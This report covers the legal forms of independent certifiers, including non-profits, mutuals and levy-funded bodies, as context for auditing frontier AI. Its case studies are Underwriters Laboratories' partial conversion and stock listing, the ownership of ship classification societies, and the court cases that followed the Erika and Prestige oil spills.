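# Legal forms for independent AI certifiers and how long their restrictions last

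## What certifying bodies do and how their legal form can restrict them

A certifier examines a product, system or organisation against a standard and publicly attests to the result. Classification societies do this for ships, testing laboratories for electrical goods, and various commissions for hospitals. A few organisations have begun to do parts of this job for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build these systems.

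Certifiers exist because most people who depend on a safety claim cannot check it. Someone buying an electric kettle, for example, cannot test whether the insulation will survive two years of steam, so they rely on a certifier. Often the kettle's maker, who wants it to pass, chooses the certifier and pays its fees. Under this arrangement, called client-pays, a lenient certifier may win more business than a strict one, at least until a product it approved fails dangerously, and buyers cannot tell which certifier is stricter.

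Founders of certifying bodies have tried to deal with this through legal form. They have set up non-profits, given customers ownership, funded the work with an industry-wide levy, or barred the body from earning money in particular ways. The choice is still fairly open for AI. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) sets out in some detail what auditors should examine and when, but does not address who should do the auditing or how to make sure that audits have consequences.

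### Standards, tests, audits, certificates and accreditation

People use "certification" loosely for several different jobs, which are easiest to tell apart by following the kettle.

Standard setting means writing down the requirements for a product, which must happen before anyone can pass or fail it. For a safe kettle, a committee specifies how hot the handle may get, how much current may leak into the casing, and what must happen when the water boils away. It can do this without examining a kettle. In testing, a laboratory takes a sample kettle, boils it dry, measures the leakage and reports the results, which strictly speaking apply only to the kettle it tested.

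Whether the next hundred thousand kettles match the sample is a question for an audit, in which an outsider examines an organisation's claims or practices with access to evidence that the public does not see. Here the auditor visits the factory and reads the purchase records, the complaints file and the log of rejected units. Mökander and colleagues make independence part of the definition of an audit, on the ground that distance between auditor and audited contributes to an objective result. Certification is the decision at the end. Someone weighs the laboratory's numbers and the auditor's findings against the standard and allows the maker to print a mark on the box. Accreditation sits one level up: another body formally recognises that the certifier is competent and impartial. (Hospitals use the word differently. There, "accreditation" commonly means certifying the hospital itself.)

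One organisation can do several of these jobs, and combining them creates further conflicts of interest. A body that both writes the standard and sells the test has a reason to write a standard that requires a lot of testing.

Standards for AI systems go out of date much faster than standards for products such as kettles. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) points out that within about a year ChatGPT changed its underlying model, began to accept images, and then began to generate them, so an audit standard written for the first version would have missed most of what mattered in the last. The paper proposes a standing board to write and revise audit standards, as accounting has, instead of a set of fixed documents. It also argues that the safety of AI, like that of nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, cannot be judged from the finished product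 alone. If so, an AI certifier needs to inspect how a company develops its systems far more than it needs to test the finished product. It also needs continuing access to the company, which can make that access easy or difficult.

### Why non-profits exist, on Hansmann's account

Later writers argue with the explanation that the legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (1981). He defines a non-profit as an organisation that may earn a surplus every year but may not pay it out to the people who control it, such as directors, officers or members. It must keep the money and use it for its purpose. He called this rule the non-distribution constraint. Economists adopted the definition, and Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) made it an assumption of their theory of why an entrepreneur would choose to found a non-profit.

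Hansmann's clearest example is charity. Suppose a company offers to deliver a hundred pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa for ten dollars. The person paying never meets the children and can't easily check whether the milk arrived, so the company's owners can send less and keep the difference. If the people in charge aren't allowed to keep the difference, they have much less reason to cheat. Hansmann called situations like this "contract failure", because customers can't police the producer through ordinary contracts. Nursing homes and hospitals have a milder version of this problem, since patients are often too ill, or know too little, to judge their care.

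The argument holds only if several conditions are all met. Customers must be unable to judge what they get, and warranties and lawsuits must not make up for that. The people in charge must be tempted mainly by money they could take home. Somebody must also enforce the rule against taking it home, but Hansmann himself wrote that this rule is often poorly policed and in many cases poorly defined.

Hansmann's theory fits certification awkwardly. It holds that the non-profit form makes an organisation a fiduciary for its patrons, meaning the people whose money supports it. In the dried milk example, the person who pays is also the one who lacks information. A client-pays certifier is paid by the kettle maker, who knows the kettle better than anyone and knows exactly what the fee buys. The kettle's eventual buyer lacks that knowledge and pays the certifier nothing directly, so loyalty to patrons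 is, if anything, the problem. The theory suits a body like Consumers Union much better, because the readers who buy its magazine, Consumer Reports, also rely on its verdicts.

*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, accepts contract failure as part of the explanation for charities that live on donations but rejects it for non-profits that serve paying customers. Hansmann (1981) had already conceded part of this point in a reply to a critic in the *Yale Law Journal*, where he wrote that he had always thought contract failure much weaker where a non-profit sells services than where it collects gifts. Nearly every certifier that charges for its work is selling services, so contract failure is weaker in its case.

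The managers of a non-profit can gain from lax certification even though it pays no dividends. It may pay them "reasonable compensation", and a chief executive whose salary tends to rise with the size of the organisation has a reason to keep clients happy. Managers may also want money for a new laboratory, a foreign office or more staff. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), in the *American Business Law Journal*, adds leisure as a motive. Poor work takes less effort as well as less money, so a manager who will receive no dividend still gains by doing it. The article concludes that non-profits and ordinary firms alike will provide the lowest quality wherever customers cannot judge it. That looks too strong for certifiers, because fires, lawsuits and rival testers do sometimes expose a bad verdict, but the point about effort still applies, since an inspector who stays an hour instead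 of a day saves effort under any legal form.

*Agents Without Principals*, an article in the *New York Law School Law Review*, makes a narrower but more relevant objection. If an industry has several non-profits, the constraint cannot help anyone choose among them. Two non-profit laboratories competing for the same kettle maker can each try to win its business by being less strict, just as two companies can.

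### Why customers sometimes own the firm

Hansmann also studies who ends up owning a firm, and why the owners are so often not investors. *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann 2006) defines an owner as someone who has the right both to control the firm and to take its net earnings. A non-profit separates these two rights and so has no owner. In practice, a firm's owners nearly always come from one group that already deals with it, whether by lending it capital, working for it, supplying it or buying from it.

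Dealing with a firm at arm's length has costs, because the firm may cheat or may be a monopoly. Owning it has costs as well: owners have to supervise managers, bear the risk and agree with each other. Write O(j) for the cost of ownership when group j owns the firm, and K(i, j) for the cost that arises when group i deals with the firm by contract under that ownership. With n groups, the efficient owner is the group j that makes the total

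O(j) + K(1, j) + K(2, j) + … + K(n, j)

as small as possible. Customers should own the firm, on this reasoning, when they are badly exposed as customers and tolerably cheap to organise as owners.

Fertiliser is the case closest to certification. When it first went on sale early in the twentieth century, farmers could not tell what was in the bag, and investor-owned producers took advantage of them. Farmers responded by setting up cooperatives to make and sell it themselves. Once farmers could verify quality, partly because of federal disclosure rules, the cooperatives lost their advantage and investor-owned firms regained the market. Life insurance has a similar history. Before American states began regulating insurers' reserves in the mid-nineteenth century, only mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, managed to sell whole-life policies, because investors could have gambled with the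 premiums and left policyholders to bear the loss.

Hansmann expects a non-profit where customers are exposed but too scattered to act as owners. Kettle buyers are plainly in that position. Kettle makers could organise well enough to own a certifier, but they would find it hard to discipline each other. Hansmann discusses a similar problem in franchises, where hardware shops often own their franchisor collectively but fast-food outlets rarely do. He suggests that a fast-food chain has to punish bad outlets severely, sometimes by expelling them, and that co-owners who expect equal treatment find this hard to do to each other. Certification consists largely of deciding which firms in a trade to turn away, so a certifier owned by those firms has the same difficulty. Customer ownership therefore looks more promising where the owners lose money when the certifier is wrong, as fire insurers do.

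### Three families of legal form

Non-profits are the first family of legal forms, and the non-distribution constraint defines them. The constraint does not determine who controls the organisation. A non-profit's founding documents may let members elect the board, let an outside body appoint it, or let the board choose its own successors. The form itself does not stop a trade from electing the board that certifies the trade's own goods. The constraint alone is also not an asset lock, which is a rule that keeps the organisation's property tied to its purpose even if the organisation is sold or converted.

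A mutual belongs to its customers or policyholders, who vote and may also receive the surplus. Hansmann stressed the point about the surplus when he complained that lawmakers kept confusing cooperatives with non-profits. Any protection comes from the owners' interest in getting the right answer.

The remaining family is modelled on utilities such as water companies, which have a secure income in exchange for close limits on what they may do. A levy on the whole industry funds the certifier, so no single firm can withhold its fee in response to a finding. Firms acting together can still press for a smaller levy or a more lenient board. The certifier's remit is narrow, and a public authority supervises it. These features concern money and oversight, so a levy-funded body may also be a non-profit in law.

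### A non-distribution constraint and an activity ban

An activity ban forbids a body from earning money in a specified way, such as by selling advice to the firms it certifies. This differs from non-profit status, though people often confuse the two. Some invented figures illustrate the difference.

Suppose a certifier collects $10 million a year in certification fees and spends $9 million on that work. It also collects $6 million a year for advising the same manufacturers on how to pass, and spends $3 million on that. Each of the two rules can apply with or without the other.

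| Rules in force | Revenue | Surplus | Most that owners can take out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $16m | $4m | $4m |
| Non-distribution constraint only | $16m | $4m | nothing |
| Activity ban only | $10m | $1m | $1m |
| Both | $10m | $1m | nothing |

Now one manufacturer, which pays $200,000 for certification and $300,000 for advice, says it will go elsewhere if its kettle fails. At the average margins above, losing this client would cost the certifier $170,000 of surplus, $20,000 from certification and $150,000 from advice. The non-distribution constraint doesn't reduce that loss, but shifts it from shareholders to the laboratory budget and staff. The activity ban cuts the loss to $20,000, even for a company that distributes all its profits. The certification fee is still at risk under either rule, so only changing who pays it can bring the loss to zero.

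American law has long treated the non-distribution constraint separately from limits on a non-profit's purpose. Some state statutes, Hansmann explained, required only that a non-profit respect the constraint and otherwise let it pursue any lawful purpose. Others also confined it to listed kinds of activity, such as charitable, scientific or educational work. Lawmakers had been moving towards the permissive version for decades, and the lists had little effect anyway. He found only one reported decision, from Illinois in 1938, that expressly upheld a refusal to charter an organisation merely because its purpose was not on the list. Federal tax law has a list too, and it includes "testing for public safety", which describes the original work of Underwriters Laboratories, the American electrical-safety tester. But permission to test for public safety does not bar an organisation from selling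 advice to the firms whose goods it tests. A founder who wants that prohibition generally has to put it in the charter, a contract or a regulator's rules.

### What it means for a restriction to last

"The rule lasted fifty years" can mean at least three things, and a certifier may pass one test while failing another.

A rule meets the legal test if it is still in force in a statute, a charter or a binding contract. Documents usually show whether it is. The rule counts as ended if it is repealed, or if the non-profit or mutual converts to a form that investors own in whole or in part.

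The conduct test is whether the body still behaves in the way the rule was meant to ensure. Suppose the kettle certifier's charter bans consulting, and the certifier sets up a sister company with the same board and brand to sell the advice. The ban no longer works, even though the charter is unchanged. Accounts and ownership records can reveal such an arrangement. In principle, a body can also keep following a rule out of habit after the legal requirement is gone, for as long as the people who formed the habit remain in charge.

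The verdict test is whether the body's judgements remain independent of the people who would gain from a different answer. A certifier can refuse all consulting work, in letter and in spirit, and still be lenient with a client that supplies a fifth of its fees. This test is by far the hardest of the three to check from outside, because a low failure rate might reflect either good products or lenient inspectors. Better evidence comes from cases where someone without a stake re-examined the same product, or where a certifier's verdicts changed when its source of pay changed.

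## How Underwriters Laboratories became a listed company

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is the best-known American tester of electrical goods. Its mark, the letters UL inside a circle, has appeared on billions of products. For more than a century no investor owned any part of it, but since April 2024 anyone has been able to buy shares in its certification business on the New York Stock Exchange. A non-profit still controls that business and writes many of the standards used in its tests.

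### From an insurers' laboratory to a non-profit

*129 Years* (Brady, 2023) dates the start of Underwriters Laboratories to 24 March 1894, when William Henry Merrill Jr., a young electrical engineer, signed his first test report in a small Chicago laboratory with $350 of equipment. Local fire insurers supplied the early money. Fire losses were rising as electricity spread through homes and businesses, and because the insurers paid for those losses, they had a financial reason to want accurate results.

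In 1901 the laboratory became an Illinois corporation called Underwriters Laboratories. UL Solutions, today's listed company, describes that corporation as a non-profit dedicated to promoting safety standards. Underwriters Laboratories published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903, and in 1906 it started a label service for goods that needed frequent inspection. It later moved its legal home to Delaware, where it is now a "charitable nonstock corporation" under a board of trustees. A nonstock corporation has no shares, so nobody can buy it.

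Manufacturers and retailers now pay for most of UL's work. UL therefore came to have the same incentives as any certifier paid by its clients, though it could not distribute profits to the people who controlled it.

### A company inside the charity

The certification business moved into a company with shares long before outside investors held any of them. Underwriters Laboratories (USA) Inc. was formed as a subsidiary in 2008 and renamed UL Inc. in 2011. In 2012 the charity transferred its testing, inspection and certification work to this subsidiary, according to UL Solutions' *Prospectus Supplement* (2025).

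The non-distribution constraint allowed the charity to move its business into a subsidiary. American law lets a charity own an ordinary company, and while non-profits held all the shares, any dividends could go only to them. The decision was the charity's own because both the business and the subsidiary belonged to it. The corporate history in the prospectus gives the date of the transfer but no reason for it.

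Because a nonstock corporation has no shares to sell, the transfer to a company with shares gave UL new options. The owner could sell some of the shares, and the company could use shares to pay its managers or buy other firms. UL has since done the first two and has agreed to do the third.

In 2021 the charity moved its standards work into a second non-profit, of which it is the only member. The three organisations took their present names in June 2022. The parent charity became UL Research Institutes, which does safety research. The second non-profit became UL Standards & Engagement, which writes standards and campaigns for them. UL Inc. became UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products and also sells software and advice. According to UL Research Institutes' announcement, *UL Enterprise Launches New Brands* (2022), the new brands would clarify each organisation's role. James Shannon,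 who spoke for the group, chaired the boards of both UL Research Institutes and UL Solutions. The certification marks did not change.

The split put standards writing and test sales in separate bodies, which in principle dealt with the conflict between the two. But the standards body owned the testing company, and by June 2023 was its only shareholder.

### The flotation and the sales that followed

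Within a year of the renaming, UL Solutions was well advanced in preparing for a listing. On 30 June 2023, the company confidentially sent the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the sixth amendment to its draft *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2023).

UL Standards & Engagement was the only seller. It first planned to offer 28 million shares at between $26 and $29, but sold 38.87 million at $28, including the extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy. UL Standards & Engagement (2024) announced that the sale closed on 16 April 2024 and that it received $1.03 billion after costs for 19.4% of its holding. It promised to spend all of this on its charitable mission, including standards, public advocacy and its sister charity's research. UL Solutions received none of the money, so the listing did not serve the usual purpose of raising capital for the company.

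Non-profit law did not prevent the listing either, because a charity may sell an asset if it keeps the proceeds for its purpose. But the listing was a partial conversion, since it gave outside investors a claim on the profits of UL certification for the first time.

The non-profit has sold shares three more times since then.

| Sale | Price per share | Shares sold | Received by the non-profit | Its votes afterwards |
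|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flotation, April 2024 | $28.00 | 38.9m | $1.03bn | 97.6% |
| Second offering, September 2024 | $49.00 | 23.0m | $1.09bn | 95.7% |
| Third offering, December 2025 | $78.00 | 14.4m | $1.09bn | 94.1% |
| Buyback, November 2026 | $79.18 | 1.6m | $0.13bn | about 94% |

Some of these percentages differ from those in the offering documents. Before the flotation, UL Solutions expected the non-profit to keep 98.4% of the votes, but the sale was larger than expected and left it with about 97.6%. The prospectus for the second offering (UL Solutions, 2024) gave 96.0%, and the figure for the third was 94.3%, both before counting the extra shares the banks had the option to buy. Share counts in UL Solutions' *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026) show that the banks bought all of these shares.

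According to secwatch.observer's *UL Solutions to acquire Worldly Holdings for $350M* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing, UL Solutions most recently agreed to buy back 1,641,817 shares from the non-profit for $130 million, with the deal due to close on 19 November 2026. If the non-profit made no other sales during the year, it was left with about 122.1 million shares, or roughly 61% of the company. The four sales total about $3.3 billion.

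### Ten votes a share, and when they end

The non-profit, UL Standards & Engagement, owns 61% of the company but casts 94% of the votes because the company has two classes of share. Investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The non-profit holds all the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Both classes have the same claim on profits. A holder can convert Class B shares into Class A shares at any time, and certain events force the conversion.

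UL Solutions states in its 2025 prospectus that the non-profit's voting control lasts until seven years after the flotation closed (16 April 2031) or until the non-profit's Class B holding drops below 35% of its size just after the flotation, whichever comes first. The holding was then about 161.1 million shares, so the threshold is about 56.4 million.

The non-profit's voting power after its shares convert depends heavily on whether 2031 or the 35% threshold comes first. If it keeps its present shares until they convert in 2031, its share of the votes falls from about 94% to 61%, and it can still elect the whole board. If it sells steadily and reaches the threshold first, it will then own some 28% of the company, assuming the total number of shares stays about the same. Crossing the threshold cuts its share of the votes from about 80% to 28%.

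Besides voting, the non-profit can nominate up to four directors. The board was to have twelve directors at the time of the proxy statement that Quartr's *UL Solutions (ULS) Proxy Filing summary* describes. Until the non-profit's share of the votes falls below 25%, the company also needs the non-profit's written consent for most mergers, acquisitions worth more than 15% of the company's market value, changes in dividend policy and the appointment of a new chief executive.

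This list protects the non-profit as an investor much more than it protects certification. For example, UL Solutions needs consent to enter a new line of business, but the clause exempts testing, certification, software and advisory work. The company can therefore expand its advisory work without consent under that clause. Buying Worldly, the supply-chain software firm described in the November filing, would cost $350 million, far below the 15% threshold for a company worth about $16 billion in August 2026.

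There is also little to keep control in non-profit hands. The company warns investors that UL Standards & Engagement could sell a controlling stake privately, leaving it under a "presently unknown third party". The only limits it mentions in that warning are securities law and a temporary agreement not to sell after each offering. The charity's money remains tied to its purpose, but the laboratory and its mark could go to another owner. Foundations also own the ship classification groups Lloyd's Register and DNV, so it is not unusual in itself for a charity to control a certifier.

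### Where the revenue comes from

UL Solutions had revenue of about $2.5 billion in 2021, $2.7 billion in 2023 and $3.1 billion in 2025. Its net income in 2023, the last full year before it went public, was $276 million. The company divides its 2025 revenue as follows, with approximate dollar amounts.

| Service | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Certification testing | 28% | $0.9bn |
| Ongoing certification, including factory inspections and labels | 33% | $1.0bn |
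| Other testing, and advisory and technical services | 30% | $0.9bn |
| Software | 9% | $0.3bn |

Certification therefore brings in about 61% of the total. The breakdown combines advice with testing that does not lead to a certificate, such as colour-matching for retailers, so it does not show how much the company earns from advice alone.

In 2025 about 65% of the company's large accounts bought software or advisory services alongside testing and certification. Its growth strategy includes raising its "share of wallet" with existing customers through more cross-selling. This puts the company in the position of the imaginary kettle certifier that also sold advice. However, it plans to sell its workplace health and safety software business, even as it buys Worldly.

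### What separates advice from certification

UL Solutions has no general ban on selling advice to the firms it certifies. Its main safeguard comes from the accreditation it needs to operate. Accreditors apply ISO/IEC 17065, an international standard for product certifiers, which bars a certifier and any other part of the same legal entity from designing, making, installing, distributing or maintaining a product it certifies.

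The company says that it has systems designed to ensure compliance, and that meeting the rules can require costly "firewalls" between the people who advise and the people who certify. These measures should stop an engineer from judging a product that a colleague designed. They do much less to reduce commercial pressure, because a manufacturer's certification and advisory fees still go to the same shareholders.

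In its annual report, UL warns that a conflict of interest could lead it to lose its accreditations or force it to sell the conflicting businesses. It also says that accreditors around the world interpret the impartiality rules differently, and that some regulators are stricter than others. The strictness of this safeguard therefore depends on the outside bodies that enforce it, but UL's managers cannot repeal it by amending the company's charter.

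### Other risks the company discloses

As a listed company, UL Solutions has to describe its weaknesses in much more detail than most certifiers do. Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning that something could happen is weak evidence that it is likely. The warnings are better evidence of where the company's interests lie.

UL Solutions says that even an isolated incident involving a product it has certified could severely damage its brand. This gives shareholders a reason to want strict testing, as strong under investor ownership as it was under a charity. The threat of being sued is a weaker incentive. The company tells investors that American law generally limits its exposure to product liability claims, because it is not usually part of the chain that makes and sells the goods, and that its contracts limit its liability further.

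UL Solutions also faces the risk that governments and retailers will stop demanding certificates. Some countries let manufacturers declare for themselves that certain products meet the rules. A substantial shift toward self-declaration would probably materially harm the company, so it has a financial interest in laws that require third-party certification.

UL also depends on a Chinese state-owned enterprise, China Certification & Inspection Group, which owns 30% of UL's Chinese joint venture. In 2025 the enterprise's staff carried out about 36% of UL's ongoing certification inspections worldwide. UL's warnings focus on losing this partner and on intervention by the Chinese government, but the independence of those inspections matters just as much to anyone relying on the UL mark.

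Some of the risk factors describe ways the non-profits' mission could hurt investors. UL Research Institutes might publish research that reflects badly on a customer's products. UL Standards & Engagement might write a standard that forces customers to redesign their products, and those customers might respond in ways that hurt UL Solutions. Some of the company's directors would be on both sides of such a dispute. In December 2025, four of them, including the chairmen of both non-profits, also sat on one or both of the non-profits' boards.

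### Whether the mission gained an endowment or a dependence

On the favourable account, UL turned an asset it could not easily spend into an endowment for public safety. The non-distribution constraint still covers the $3.3 billion. Brady, writing as president of UL Research Institutes and chair of the standards body, reported that the organisations had announced a $1.8 billion commitment to public safety in 2022, so the spending plans predated the flotation. The non-profit also still controls the company, and at the 2026 dividend of 14.5 cents a quarter, its shares bring in about another $70 million a year.

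On a more critical view, the standards body still has a large financial interest in the company's share price. At the price of the November buyback, its remaining shares were worth about $9.7 billion, nearly three times what it has raised by selling shares. A 1% change in the share price changes their value by about $97 million, more than a year of dividends. MarketBeat's *Insider Selling* gives a share price range of $61.64 to $107.54 for the twelve months to August 2026, over which the value of the holding would have varied by more than $5 billion.

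Owning these shares could influence the standards body, because a strict standard that drives away UL Solutions' customers would lower their value, while a standard that legislators make compulsory would tend to raise it. Brady gives an example of a compulsory standard. In 2023 the New York City Council required electric bikes and other powered mobility devices to be certified to UL standards, which he credited to the combined efforts of all three UL organisations. The law may well be good policy, because battery fires are a serious danger, and its benefits do not all go to UL, because any accredited laboratory may do the testing. Still, a charity that owns most of a large certifier has a financial interest when it campaigns for compulsory certification.

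The pressure on any single standard is probably slight. UL has written about 1,700 standards, and UL Solutions has more than 80,000 customers and can charge for the new tests that a redesigned product needs. The temptation is stronger in general policy, especially in the choice between third-party certification and self-declaration. None of this is evidence that anyone has compromised a standard.

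Dependence on certification income also predates the listing. When one charity did everything, fees from manufacturers presumably helped to pay for its standards work. The flotation gave the standards body a way to reduce that dependence by selling shares and investing the money elsewhere, but each sale brings it closer to the 35% threshold at which it would lose control of the certifier. So far it has kept most of the shares, so it remains heavily exposed to the certifier's share price.

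Incentives have changed more clearly inside the company, because its managers can now own shares in it. After a share sale in August 2026, the chief executive of UL Solutions still held stock worth about $14 million, according to MarketBeat. Her wealth now depends on the company's profits and reputation in a way that the old legal form ruled out.

### The missing evidence on quality

None of this shows whether UL's verdicts became more lenient. The measures UL Solutions gives investors are mostly commercial. It reports more than 650 technical accreditations, and it keeps about 99% of its 500 largest customers from year to year. Accreditations show that outside bodies consider its procedures acceptable. Manufacturers might stay with a certifier because it is rigorous, because its mark is famous or because it is lenient, so customer retention doesn't show how strict UL is.

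A useful comparison would cover the years before and after 2012, when certification moved into a company, and before and after 2024, when investors bought into it. It might count recalls of products carrying the UL mark, or the share of products that fail their first test. Better still, an independent laboratory could buy marked products in shops and retest them. Without such data, the effect of the new ownership on quality remains unknown, and the company's commercial figures are no substitute. There has also been little time for faults to appear in products certified since April 2024.

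## Ship classification societies under different legal forms

Four of the largest ship classification societies do the same work under similar rules but differ in ownership. Comparing them gives a rough idea of the effect of ownership, which a single certifier's history cannot separate from other changes in the same years. Lloyd's Register and DNV belong to foundations, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) is a non-profit with no owner, and Bureau Veritas is listed on the Paris stock exchange. European port authorities also publish how often each society's ships fail inspection.

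### What a classification society does

A classification society writes rules for the strength of a ship's hull and the reliability of its engines and steering, then checks individual ships against them. *Classification societies* (2022), a guide from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), describes the process. Engineers review the plans for a new ship. Surveyors attend the shipyard and the sea trials, and visit the factories that supply key parts. If the ship passes, the society issues a certificate and the ship is "in class".

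To stay in class, the ship has to pass surveys on a five-year cycle. The annual survey takes a few hours to a few days, and a more thorough one takes place about halfway through the cycle. The special survey every fifth year can last several weeks and may include measuring the steel's thickness with ultrasound. Surveyors examine only a sample of the structure, and between visits the society relies on the owner to report damage. For this reason, IACS stresses that a certificate shows compliance with the society's rules and does not guarantee that the ship is seaworthy.

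Insurers, lenders, charterers and governments nevertheless rely on it. The country where an owner registers a ship, called the flag state, must ensure the ship is safe. Many flag states lack the engineers for this and delegate the inspections to a classification society, which in that role is called a recognised organisation. The society then issues government safety certificates as well as its own. A ship that loses its class generally loses the government certificates too.

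All these people depend on the verdict, but the shipowner chooses the society and pays its fees. (For a new ship, the yard may do so.)

### Four societies and their owners

Insurers or underwriters helped start all four societies, so people who lost money when ships sank had an early say in them. They also provided much of the demand for the work of Lloyd's Register, which was founded in 1760. Subscriptions to its Register Book, which began in 1764, paid surveyors to rate the condition of ships.

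Shipowners objected that a ship could come to keep the highest class only for a limited period, however well its owner maintained it. They set up a rival register in 1799, which AIM25's *Lloyd's Register*, an archive catalogue entry, attributes to this limit. The two registers competed until both were close to bankruptcy, and they merged in 1834. The original society's readers paid for its surveys, but this did not protect it from a competitor that shipowners preferred.

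Lloyd's Register later became an industrial and provident society, a British form used by co-operatives and bodies that serve the community. On 2 July 2012 it became a company limited by shares, all owned by a charity, the Lloyd's Register Foundation. The group has since kept ship classification but given up much of its work outside shipping. It sold its rail business in 2015, and its energy business became a separate consultancy in 2020. In 2021 LRQA, which certifies companies' management systems, left the charity's group and became independent with backing from Goldman Sachs Asset Management.

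ABS began by certifying people. *The History of the American Bureau of Shipping* (Evangelista, Wade and colleagues, 2013), the organisation's own account, describes a meeting in New York in 1861 under John Divine Jones, president of the country's largest marine insurer. The founders wanted to ensure that ships' captains were competent. Each contributed $700, and their association charged no fees for its first two years. New York incorporated it in April 1862. It published its first register of ships in 1867 and took its present name in 1898.

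ABS has no shares, pays no dividends and must spend any surplus from classification on improving that service. But its clients help to run it, because it draws its board from its members, who include shipowners, shipbuilders, insurers, engineers and officials. In 2012 it had nearly 1,200 members, and its directors included people from Chevron Shipping, the tanker arm of an oil company, and Keppel, which built ships and offshore rigs. With so many members, no single client is likely to dominate.

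Norwegian insurers founded Det Norske Veritas, now DNV, in 1864 as a national alternative to foreign societies. It loosened its ties to the insurers in 1907 and became a self-owned foundation in 1978, according to the timeline in DNV's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It gained an outside investor in September 2013, when it merged with the German society Germanischer Lloyd. According to DNV's *New vision*, the investment firm Mayfair owned Germanischer Lloyd and received 36.5% of the merged group. The foundation held the other 63.5%.

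The merger had partly converted the group to investor ownership, and the foundation reversed this after four years. In December 2017 DNV announced that the foundation had agreed to buy Mayfair's whole stake and that the group would keep all the cash it generated.

DNV is owned by a foundation, but its employees share in its profits. In 2025 their profit share came to 1,457 million Norwegian kroner, or about 95,000 kroner per employee on average. The total was about 21% of DNV's earnings before that payment, depreciation, interest and tax. A DNV surveyor therefore has a small personal stake in the group's results, which include fees from the owners whose ships DNV inspects. The foundation also uses the money for its own purposes, and in 2025 it set up a research fund of 2 billion kroner that, according to DNV, will pay for basic science outside the group.

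Bureau Veritas came to be owned by outside shareholders. According to its *Our history*, two underwriters and an insurance broker founded it in Antwerp in 1828 to keep underwriters informed about the premiums in use, and it moved to Paris in 1832. Wendel, a French investment company, reports in *Bureau Veritas* that it bought 19% of the company in 1995, held 99.2% by 2004, and listed it on the stock exchange in 2007. After selling more shares in September 2025, Wendel kept about 21% of the capital and 35% of the votes.

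Wendel puts its total investment in Bureau Veritas at €931 million and its receipts from share sales and dividends at about €5.2 billion. Much of that came from investors who bought Bureau Veritas shares from Wendel, so not all of it left the company. Still, a non-distribution constraint would have ruled out a private gain of this kind. Bureau Veritas's size gives it some protection against pressure from individual clients. According to the rating agency EthiFinance, its 25 largest clients supplied only 12% of revenue in 2025. But that figure covers the whole group, and a large shipowner could still matter a great deal to the marine division or a local office.

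### Advice and other commercial work

None of the four societies is under a general ban on selling advice. IACS says that a classification society has no commercial interest in designing, building, owning, operating, repairing, insuring or chartering ships. That list does not include advice, and the societies sell a good deal of it.

| Society | Other work | Separation from classification |
|---|---|---|
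| Lloyd's Register | Maritime advice, and software for voyage planning and compliance | Within the same foundation-owned group |
| ABS | Technical advice, training and industrial certification | In a for-profit affiliate, ABS Group |
| DNV | Advice, software, and certification in energy, health and other fields | The maritime division sells both classification and advice |
| Bureau Veritas | Testing, inspection and certification in most industries, and marine engineering advice | Marine advice in a separate subsidiary |

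Classification no longer accounts for most of DNV's revenue. In 2025, the maritime division, which sells advice as well as classification, brought in 11.7 billion of DNV's 35.3 billion kroner, slightly less than the energy division.

ABS has separated classification from its other work most clearly. The non-profit classifies ships, and a for-profit affiliate, ABS Group, does the rest. But ABS Group's *Company History* calls ABS its parent, and Evangelista and colleagues report that the leaders of the two organisations adopted a common strategic direction in 2011. The arrangement keeps the accounts separate, but a shipowner can still threaten to take both kinds of business elsewhere.

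### The Erika and the Prestige

Two oil spills led courts to examine what classification societies owe to people who never hired them. On 12 December 1999 the Erika, a 24-year-old Maltese-flagged tanker, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Italian society RINA had classed the ship and issued safety certificates on Malta's behalf. Prosecutors alleged that RINA had certified the ship in 1998 despite serious corrosion, and had let it keep trading in November 1999 after a surveyor noticed more corrosion.

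In January 2008 a criminal court in Paris convicted RINA, the oil company Total, the ship's owner and the ship's manager of negligently causing pollution. It fined RINA €375,000 and ordered the four to pay €192 million in damages between them. RINA argued that it shared Malta's immunity from foreign courts because it had acted for Malta. The Paris appeal court held in 2010 that RINA had waived any immunity by taking part in the proceedings. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases, upheld RINA's conviction and its liability for damages in September 2012.

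ABS fared better over the Prestige, a 26-year-old tanker under the Bahamian flag. Its hull failed off north-western Spain in November 2002, and it sank six days later after spilling much of its 77,000-tonne cargo of fuel oil. Spain sued ABS in New York, alleging that it had recklessly certified a ship with an unsound hull. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2008 because an international convention on oil spills required such claims to be heard in Spanish courts. An appeal court revived it the following year because the United States had never joined the convention.

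The judge ruled for ABS again in 2010, holding that a classification society did not owe a coastal state the duty Spain claimed. In August 2012 the appeal court upheld the result on the narrower ground that, even if such a duty existed, Spain had not produced enough evidence that ABS had been reckless. The court did not decide whether a society could ever be liable to a coastal state under American law.

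European courts have since made immunity harder to claim. France brought its own case against ABS over the Prestige, and in April 2019 the Cour de cassation refused ABS immunity, treating classification as a private service separable from work done for a flag state. In May 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in a case against RINA over a ferry that sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than a thousand people. It held that a society can claim a state's immunity only where it exercises public powers, and that checking a ship against technical rules does not normally involve such powers.

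Neither of the societies that certified the tankers had outside investors. ABS was a non-profit, and RINA belonged entirely to an Italian non-profit body. The two accidents show that a certifier can face serious accusations of laxity, and in RINA's case a conviction, without any shareholders pressing for profit. They are too few to establish a failure rate, especially since each society classes thousands of ships.

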